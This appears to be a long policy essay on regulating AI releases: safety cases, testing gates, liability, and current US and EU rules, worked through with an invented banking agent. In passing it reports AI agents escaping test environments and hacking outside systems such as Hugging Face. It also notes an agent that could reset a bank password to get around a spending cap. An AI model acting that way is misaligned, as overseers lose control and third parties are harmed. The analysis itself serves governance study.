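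Deference means relying on AI advisers to judge whether another system is safe. The developer has to show that the advisers' judgements are at least as reliable as those of human experts, and that the advisers give them honestly. Showing that the advisers are honest takes a trustworthiness argument, so deference does not remove the need for one. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability arguments towards deference as systems became too complicated for people to assess.

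### A safety case for the invented agent

Suppose the developer of the invented agent starts with a case for the release it wants, to 200 million users on one day with runs of up to a week. Its top claim is that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 will cause a user a serious loss. It offers four sub-claims:

- On runs of up to a day, the agent causes a serious loss less than once in 10,000 runs.
- On longer runs, it does so no more often.
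- Outsiders can't steer it with false invoices or instructions hidden in emails.
- If it goes wrong, the user notices in time to recover most of the money.

The evidence on short runs is good. If the agent caused a serious loss in one of every 10,000 runs on average, the chance of it completing 30,000 runs without a serious loss would be only about 5%. So the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, if the test runs resemble real use. The developer could support the claims about outsiders and recovery with attack tests and trials of its alerts.

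The claim about longer runs has no evidence behind it. If the developer estimated the weekly risk by multiplying the daily risk by seven, the result could be 7 serious losses in 10,000 runs, which is more than the top claim allows. That estimate would also assume that every day starts afresh, but an agent that works for a week carries over its notes and unfinished tasks. It might file a false invoice as genuine on Monday and pay it on Friday, or lose track of an instruction that the user gave on the first day. One-day runs would rarely reveal such failures.

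The top claim is also too weak. With a billion runs a day, a rate of 1 serious loss per 10,000 runs would mean 100,000 serious losses every day. A reviewer should reject that target before looking at the evidence.

The developer could now go and do the missing tests. Or it could change the release until it no longer needs the claim about longer runs. The simplest change is to stop every run after 24 hours. For this to work, the agent also has to erase its notes, since seven one-day runs that share the same notes are really a week-long run. A spending cap doesn't make mistakes rarer, but it limits what each one costs. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because an agent that is already misbehaving might ignore an instruction to spend less. A small first group limits the total damage. The revised case might look like this:

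| Part of the case | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Top claim | During a 30-day trial, no user will lose money for good, and the agent will not send private information to strangers |
| Setting | The final version of the agent, 5,000 adult volunteers, real bank accounts, and runs that end after 24 hours with all notes erased |
| Sub-claim on money | The agent cannot spend more than $100 a day from one user's accounts, and the developer will refund every unwanted payment |
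| Evidence | The payment system refused all 10,000 payments above the cap that testers attempted, and the developer has set aside $15 million for refunds |
| Sub-claim on email | The agent can write only to people the user has already written to |
| Evidence | A separate mail filter blocked every message to a new address in tests |
| Doubt | With access to the inbox, the agent could reset the bank password and get around the cap |
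| Answer | The filter hides all messages from the bank, and the bank accepts a new password only from the user's phone |
| Residual risk | Up to $500,000 a day in refunds, and mistaken emails to people the user knows, which nobody can take back |
| Reopens if | The developer changes the model, the cap, the time limit or the number of users; a payment exceeds the cap; an attack succeeds; or the 30 days end |

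This case no longer depends on how the agent behaves during a long run, and it depends little on the 30,000 clean runs. Those runs contained no serious failures, but they don't show how often the agent makes a $40 mistake, the kind the cap still allows. A careful reviewer would therefore rely on the maximum loss, which for 5,000 users is $500,000 a day, or $15 million over the trial. A large company can refund that amount. For 200 million users, the maximum loss would be $20 billion a day.

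A reviewer might still reject the case. The promise about private information covers only strangers, so the agent could still send a user's medical results to their employer, which could do more harm than losing $100. The developer could let the agent draft emails but have the user send them. This would make the agent less useful, but so does requiring it to stop every night. It seems fair to accept a weaker product in exchange for releasing it before the tests are complete.

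The trial would produce 750,000 runs. If none caused a serious loss, the developer could be about 95% confident that the rate of such losses was below 1 in 250,000. However, all of them would be one-day runs capped at $100, so the developer would learn nothing about week-long runs. If it wants to offer those later, it should run them on simulated accounts during the trial. The limits are good substitutes for the missing tests only while they stay in place.

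### How much the duty demands

A duty to justify a release can mean very different things. The weakest version only requires developers to disclose their reasons. Buhl and colleagues describe a form of it in which developers must send the regulator a safety case, but the regulator can't punish them or restrict the release. They see this as a possible first step, because officials would learn how to review safety cases and could ask for more power if the risks turned out to be serious. But a developer could satisfy this duty with a bad argument. For example, the maker of the hypothetical agent could write to the regulator that long runs are probably fine and release the agent to everyone the same day.

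A stronger duty would require developers to give reasons that meet a standard. The regulator might publish guidance on what evidence it expects, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, and penalise developers whose arguments fall short. After an accident, it could also use the safety case to decide whether the developer was negligent. A sensible standard would require evidence covering the longest run a product allows, so the first safety case for the invented agent would fail. But if the regulator read that case only after the release, 200 million people might already have the agent.

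The scope of the standard also matters. King distinguishes between checking that a company has followed its own safety framework and judging whether that framework is good enough, and compares this to marking an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes far more work. A company with a weak framework could still pass the simpler check. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would make that check at large developers, and licensed verifiers would judge the adequacy of the safety practices only at the very largest.

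The strongest duty is to persuade a reviewer before release, as nuclear operators have to do. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a particularly strict version. If outside auditors found a company's argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development as well as release until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover opposes relying on this, partly because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

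A duty to persuade is already a kind of gate, because the developer can't release the product until the reviewer agrees. If the reviewer would accept the 24-hour limit in place of week-long runs, the developer still has a choice. The duty becomes a testing gate when only test results can persuade the reviewer.

A duty to justify is likely to turn into required tests gradually. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn their guidance into hard standards wherever they can, like the aviation rule that a navigation system must locate an aircraft to within 10 nautical miles at a set reliability. Reviewers who have judged 20 banking agents will know which tests convinced them, and the developer of the next one will want to see the list. This is a good way to arrive at required tests because people will have learned which ones are informative before requiring them. The duty can also become weaker.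 If a release may go ahead whenever the reviewer misses a deadline, a developer with a busy reviewer has to give reasons but doesn't have to persuade anyone.

Amodei outlines legislation that would combine arguments with tests. It would include risk assessment requirements, testing, auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development.

### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

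OpenAI has proposed applying such a duty to the overall capability of AI systems. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles. They say the limits should evolve, and that moving past each one should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

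Altman and Brockman want every frontier developer to accept the limits, so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says that when one of its agents got out of a test environment in September, it temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models, and that this cost it ground against competitors. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a little harsh, since a shared commitment to show safeguards is a start. However, "demonstrating" safeguards implies convincing someone, and so far nobody is responsible for judging them.

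OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out a more detailed version earlier that month. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the main passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate new models and to have experts attack the safety cases before anyone uses the models. Developers would also commit to staying below a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

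The limit would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the negative of the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural.

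Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

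The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily game the limit by changing its training to make the loss worse while leaving the model just as capable. And if companies could do no more pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another problem from Anthropic's reply,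 which is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would mostly solve this.

A flawed measurement may still be better than none. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game a perplexity limit. For example, a company could probably build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. But Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a viable safety case is even easier to game, because it involves no concrete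 measurement.

Kaplan's objections concern when a company should have to show its safeguards, not whether it should. They suggest that the trigger should depend on the finished model. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring seems especially relevant, since Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether monitoring still works. But none of these measures would identify every product that needs a justification. For example, connecting an existing model to 200 million bank accounts would not change the model's loss.

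## The case for acting after release

Under required testing or a duty to justify, someone has to decide in advance which products need examining, and the invented agent could easily be missed. A third approach would make neither tests nor written reasons compulsory before release. Developers would run their own internal controls, victims could sue, and governments would keep emergency powers for dangers that can't wait for a court. Companies would pay for harm after it happened, so nobody would have to predict which products are harmful.

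### The White House accord

The Trump administration has gone some way towards this position. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

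1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
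4. An independent committee of the board hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

In one way this goes further than a rule about release, because the controls already apply during training. But none of the layers sets an acceptable level of risk or makes release depend on the auditor's findings. Suppose the developer of the invented agent had signed, and its auditor reported that nobody was monitoring runs longer than a day. The board committee would have to get this fixed, but the developer could release the agent to 200 million users in the meantime. The accord also creates no new legal requirements.

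The accord is voluntary, which its defenders see as an advantage. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", praised the industry's self-policing and promised not to "stifle" AI. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang made the commercial argument that companies earn trust by being safe. Amodei was more reserved and called the accord only "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, which might one day become law.

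Huang's argument works best when the people at risk are the customers and can tell which products are dangerous. Someone who loses $4,000 to a banking agent will probably stop using it and tell their friends. But a hospital attacked with the help of a model may not be a customer of the company that released it, in which case it can't put pressure on the company by switching to a competitor.

Internal controls also depend on executives heeding warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A strong board committee might have overruled the executives, but only if the warnings had reached it.

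Acting after release relies on emergency powers as a backstop. The government can already halt some releases, as it did when it suspended Fable 5, and some bills would give it clearer powers to issue emergency orders. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump is also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, and that OpenAI's Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation doesn't prove that OpenAI would get special treatment, but a system that relies on officials to step in needs people to believe that they would do so whichever company was involved.

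### Lawsuits or safety rules

The threat of a lawsuit puts more pressure on a company than a voluntary promise does, because a court can make the company pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares making people pay for accidents afterwards with regulating their behaviour beforehand. The better choice depends on whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it caused, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that liability should deal with most ordinary accidents, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

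A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets out part of this argument mathematically. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·h. But a company that worries only about lawsuits minimises x + p(x)·r·min(h, y), where r is the chance of being sued and y is the company's assets. For example, a company that could do $3 trillion of harm, can pay $1 trillion and has a 50% chance of being sued will be only as careful as if the harm were $500 billion.

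Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets a single standard to suit the average. The safest companies then spend too much on care and the most dangerous ones too little. Shavell finds that combining the two is usually best, with a lower standard for everyone and liability to make the more dangerous companies do more. But if companies are very unlikely to be sued or could pay very little, liability adds nothing to regulation.

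#### Who knows the risk

As Buhl and colleagues argue, developers know much more about their models than regulators do, and this favours liability. But a government may know things that a developer doesn't, such as which groups are trying to make a biological weapon. In an extension of Shavell's model, only the regulator knows something that affects the risk for every company. If companies underestimate that risk, they take even less care than they would from the weakness of lawsuits alone.

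Companies also choose how much to learn about a product's risks before launching it. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) studies how a regulator could get a firm to learn enough when it can penalise the firm only after damage occurs, and only up to a limit. Under penalties designed to do this, firms with more initial reason to expect damage gather more evidence before launch. Ordinary lawsuits may work less well. The paper discusses a lawsuit over lead paint sold in the decades before its 1978 ban, which centred on the accusation that the makers knew of the danger. If a case depends on what a company knew, the company has some reason to avoid tests that might reveal a danger, unless courts also punish it for failing to look.

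#### Who can pay

Frontier developers could pay for most ordinary accidents. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic described a path to more than $2 trillion in a leaked share prospectus. But a valuation isn't cash, and much of it would vanish after a disaster. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no company could pay damages on that scale.

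Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to compensate all its victims. Compulsory insurance could help. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that such a company won't buy insurance voluntarily, because it gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never have to pay. Insurance also has limits. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe how American law caps liability for a nuclear power accident at the most insurance the industry can get. This gets money to victims quickly, but the damage could be far greater than the cap.

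#### Who will be sued

Shavell expects fewer lawsuits when harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. Both are likely with AI. A hospital may never learn which model its attackers used, and a user who loses $40 to the invented agent won't hire a lawyer. If 100,000 users a day lost $40 each, the total would be $4 million a day, but recovering it would take a class action or a state attorney general. Kierans and colleagues add that developers' secrecy about their testing makes it hard to establish who is liable.

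Voluntary promises may help victims in court. American courts ask whether a company's precautions were reasonable, even if its whole industry takes the same ones. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one either, but the owner still lost because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A judge could likewise treat the accord's four layers as evidence of what a careful developer does, which would give the accord more force than its signatories may have intended. Congress could also make lawsuits easier, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to do so, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

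#### What each system costs to run

Courts have to act only when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to check every company. This is a strong argument for liability in an industry with a million small companies. But the United States has only about five frontier developers, so regulating them would be fairly cheap.

Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only about half of the money awarded in American injury and damage cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under a separate US scheme for vaccine injuries. The paper considers lawsuits reasonably well suited to harms from products like consumer robots and self-driving cars, but questions whether they should have any role in governing how companies develop frontier models.

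Together, the four factors favour lawsuits for unwanted payments and similar losses, at least if many people who each lost a little can sue as a group. Lawsuits are a poor way to prevent a biological attack, because no company could pay for the damage and investigators might never find out which model the attackers used.

### California against OpenAI

A case now before a California court tests some of this. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances (activities that interfere with the rights of a whole community). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models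 it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards.

OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, told Boone that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

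The attack took place during internal testing, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered it. Liability has an advantage here, because a court can hold a company responsible for harm at any stage.

The case also shows how much acting after release depends on somebody noticing the harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has since admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The investigation therefore revealed incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily, even though Bonta says the company mostly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

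California wants only $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, they would owe $400,000 in total. Counting every misled customer would produce a much larger sum. Bonta is also asking for court orders that could matter far more than the fines. They would require OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

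The lawsuit came four months after the attack, which is fairly quick for a legal case but slow compared with AI development. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, and a week later OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide. The latest report, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 23 November 2026), covers a newsletter in which Bonta defended the suit. No ruling had been reported by early December, so it remains unclear whether these state laws can govern how a company tests AI.

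Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, is more relevant to release because it concerns ChatGPT as the public used it. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the claims include negligence and strict liability, which can make a company pay even if it took care. The complaint cites the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT extensively. If Florida wins, developers will have a stronger reason to be careful with their next products.

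### What waiting costs

Supporters of acting after release also point to the good a delayed product would have done. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 American law that made companies prove a new drug worked before they could sell it. After it passed, the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more by missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss comparable to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

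Later researchers questioned how much of the fall the law had caused. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but that the decline was larger in the United States. So regulation probably explains some, but not all, of the decline.

Two studies from 2008 looked at a later American reform that sped up drug reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that it saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Faster reviews can be worth having even if rushed decisions are worse.

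These results apply only loosely to AI. Peltzman studied a requirement to prove that drugs work, and nobody is proposing that OpenAI prove that ChatGPT is useful. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, whereas someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. But a model may be out of date within months, so a 45-day delay takes up a much larger share of its useful life than of a drug's.

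Delay could also keep useful tools from defenders. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix them before criminals find them with another model. This is a good argument against keeping such a model from everyone, but not against giving it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. However, the hospitals that most need help may not be among the chosen partners. The case for a wider release becomes stronger once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

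### When a test is worth its delay

We can compare these costs with the benefits of a test in a simple formula. If a developer fixes any serious flaw that the test finds, the test is worth its delay when

q·s·H > T·c + (1−q)·f·B

Here q is the chance that the product has a serious flaw, s is the chance that the test finds it, and H is the harm that fixing it would avoid. The left side is therefore the harm we can expect the test to prevent. On the right, T is the delay in days and c is the cost per day. The last term accounts for false alarms. A product without a serious flaw has a chance f of failing the test, and each such failure costs B.

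Suppose the invented agent has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that would cost users $10 billion, or $50 each, and a test has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The test takes 45 days, and each day of delay costs $2 million, or one cent per user. If there is no flaw, the test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, which would cost $200 million. The test then prevents $100 million of expected harm at an expected cost of $99.8 million ($90 million from the delay and $9.8 million from false alarms), so it is only just worth doing.

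Small changes can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the test | Worth the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $99.8 million | Yes, barely |
| The test finds only 25% of serious flaws | $50 million | $99.8 million | No |
| The test takes 46 days | $100 million | $101.8 million | No |
| Withdrawal and refunds after release would prevent 80% of the harm anyway | $20 million | $99.8 million | No |
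| The harm is $1 trillion | $10 billion | $99.8 million | Yes, easily |

Halving a test's chance of finding a flaw halves its benefit but leaves its cost the same. Requiring a weak test can therefore do more harm than good, even if the danger is real.

Withdrawal and refunds matter because H should include only the harm that the test would prevent and later action would not. If the developer can stop the agent within an hour and refund the unwanted payments, H is small and acting after release looks sensible. But if the flaw helps someone release a virus, withdrawing the model afterwards won't reduce H.

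The formula is much less useful when nobody knows H. If the harm could be anywhere between $1 billion and $1 trillion, the test in the example prevents between $10 million and $10 billion of expected harm. A developer who wants to release quickly can pick the low figure, a worried regulator can pick the high one, and there may be no evidence to show which is right. The developer will often estimate q and s as well.

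The formula fails if H has no upper limit. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, a 1% chance of causing $100 billion, a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds another $1 billion to the expected harm, so the total grows without limit. Under the formula, any test with the slightest chance of finding the flaw would then be worth running, even if it took a century. We could ignore harms above some amount, but then the answer would depend on the amount we chose. For risks like these, it makes more sense to limit the probability of a catastrophe, for example to the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention, although someone would still have to estimate that probability before release.

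## What current laws and bills require

No law in force sets how small the chance of a catastrophe must be before a developer may release a model. The European Union and California require developers to document how they manage the risk, but mostly leave the decision to release to them. The US government has a voluntary review. Congress has several bills on the subject but has passed none.

To compare these rules, suppose the hypothetical agent runs on a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, which puts it above the usual legal thresholds. Its developer earns $10 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. The developer could release the agent tomorrow in California and the EU. It would have to write some documents, but no official would have to approve them.

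| Rule | Needed before release | Who judges | If evidence is missing | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A report to the EU's AI Office justifying the risk | The developer, and later the AI Office | Release can go ahead | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on risk assessments | The developer | Release can go ahead | Nobody, under this law |
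| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The developer | Release can go ahead | Nobody, under this law |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer, then an auditor | Release can go ahead | Nobody, under this law |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory; a voluntary review of up to 30 days | Federal officials | Unclear | Nobody, under the order |
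| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A public report on risk assessments | The developer, with a licensed verifier checking its safeguards | Release can go ahead | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Taking part in federal tests | The Energy Department | No release until the developer takes part | The bill itself bars release outside the programme |

The developer is responsible for harm under all of these rules. The FRONTIER Act would protect outside verifiers, but not the developer, from nearly all lawsuits.

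### Europe asks for reasons

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a justification duty. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them against attack, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report covers most of what a safety case would. It must give "a detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced that decision.

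Nobody has to accept the report, though. The developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk, decides whether the model meets them, and sends the report by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

The Commission's powers apply afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, demand changes, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the maker of the invented agent, a careless justification could lead to a fine of up to $300 million, which is 3% of its turnover.

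Even if the agent ran on a model already on sale, its access to bank accounts and week-long runs could well require an updated report. The Code calls for an update when new tools, more computing power in use or a new kind of product materially undermine the earlier justification. If the developer is making the change itself, it has to finish the update before releasing the change. The Code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer would therefore have to explain why an agent that nobody has watched for more than a day will stay under control for a week, but would not have to report how often it makes ordinary errors such as paying the wrong invoice.

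### Whether the AI Act covers testing

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such testing.

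The argument relies on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On this reading, an agent's escape during a test would not violate this law, though it may violate others.

The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent that has escaped onto the internet is operating in those conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an unplanned escape hardly fits that definition. A stronger reply may be that, under the Act's preamble, developers are expected to evaluate these models before their first release, which would be hard to enforce if the Act did not apply until then. The Commission would also have a stronger case if the agents ran on models already on sale in Europe, because the exemption ends when a model goes on the market.

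If the lawyers are right, the Commission could ask the maker of the hypothetical agent why it thought the release was acceptable, but could do nothing under the Act about an escape during the 30,000 test runs.

### State laws hold developers to their own promises

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

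*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains the thinking behind this. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a way to check it. Later laws can draw on what the state has learned. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

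A company's legal duty depends heavily on what it promised, which is a weakness in the law. If the invented agent's developer has promised to test every agent for as long as its longest permitted run, the attorney general could sue it for skipping the week-long runs. If it has promised only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general has much less to enforce. The law lists subjects that every framework must cover and forbids misleading statements, but a cautious company can still end up with stricter obligations than one that makes vague promises.

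In California, then, the developer could release the agent immediately. It might not need a new report, since connecting a model to a bank doesn't clearly make it "substantially modified".

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. It did not cover the OpenAI agents' hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says that was a mistake. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into another company's computers normally causes neither. Nine days after Pho's article, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

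New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical incident. The version that the legislature first passed would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was removed in negotiations with the governor. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban.

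Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit may come long after the agent has reached its 200 million users. Neither law would stop the developer from releasing the agent tomorrow, and in January the developer would mainly have to produce a report.

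CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the strictest bills failed and the modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three laws together pull American regulation towards something like the EU's AI Act. That is a fair description of the paperwork they require, but the European Commission can take a model off the market, while the state laws only punish a developer for breaking the rules about frameworks, reports and audits.

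### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models, lasting up to 30 days. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls it a de facto licensing system. By 13 October the administration had not published the framework behind the review, so outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments.

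A licence is mandatory, but the review is legally optional, so the maker of the hypothetical agent could release the agent without any paperwork. In practice, a company that plans to spend billions on its next model has good reason to cooperate, because officials can restrict releases. In June, the government suspended Fable 5 through export controls, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved partners.

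"De facto licensing" seems a reasonable description of what the largest developers face, though the evidence isn't conclusive. The Fable 5 order followed a report of a jailbreak, not a refusal to cooperate, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for a limited release. An ordinary licence would be better for these developers in some ways, because the law would specify what an applicant had to show and how to appeal against a refusal. Under the current arrangement, a developer can't know whether 30,000 one-day runs are enough evidence, or what happens if officials are still undecided on day 30.

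### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. Its 22 July text sets duties for three sizes of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report before or at the time of release, and must report critical incidents. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verifier. The maker of the invented agent would have to meet all of these requirements.

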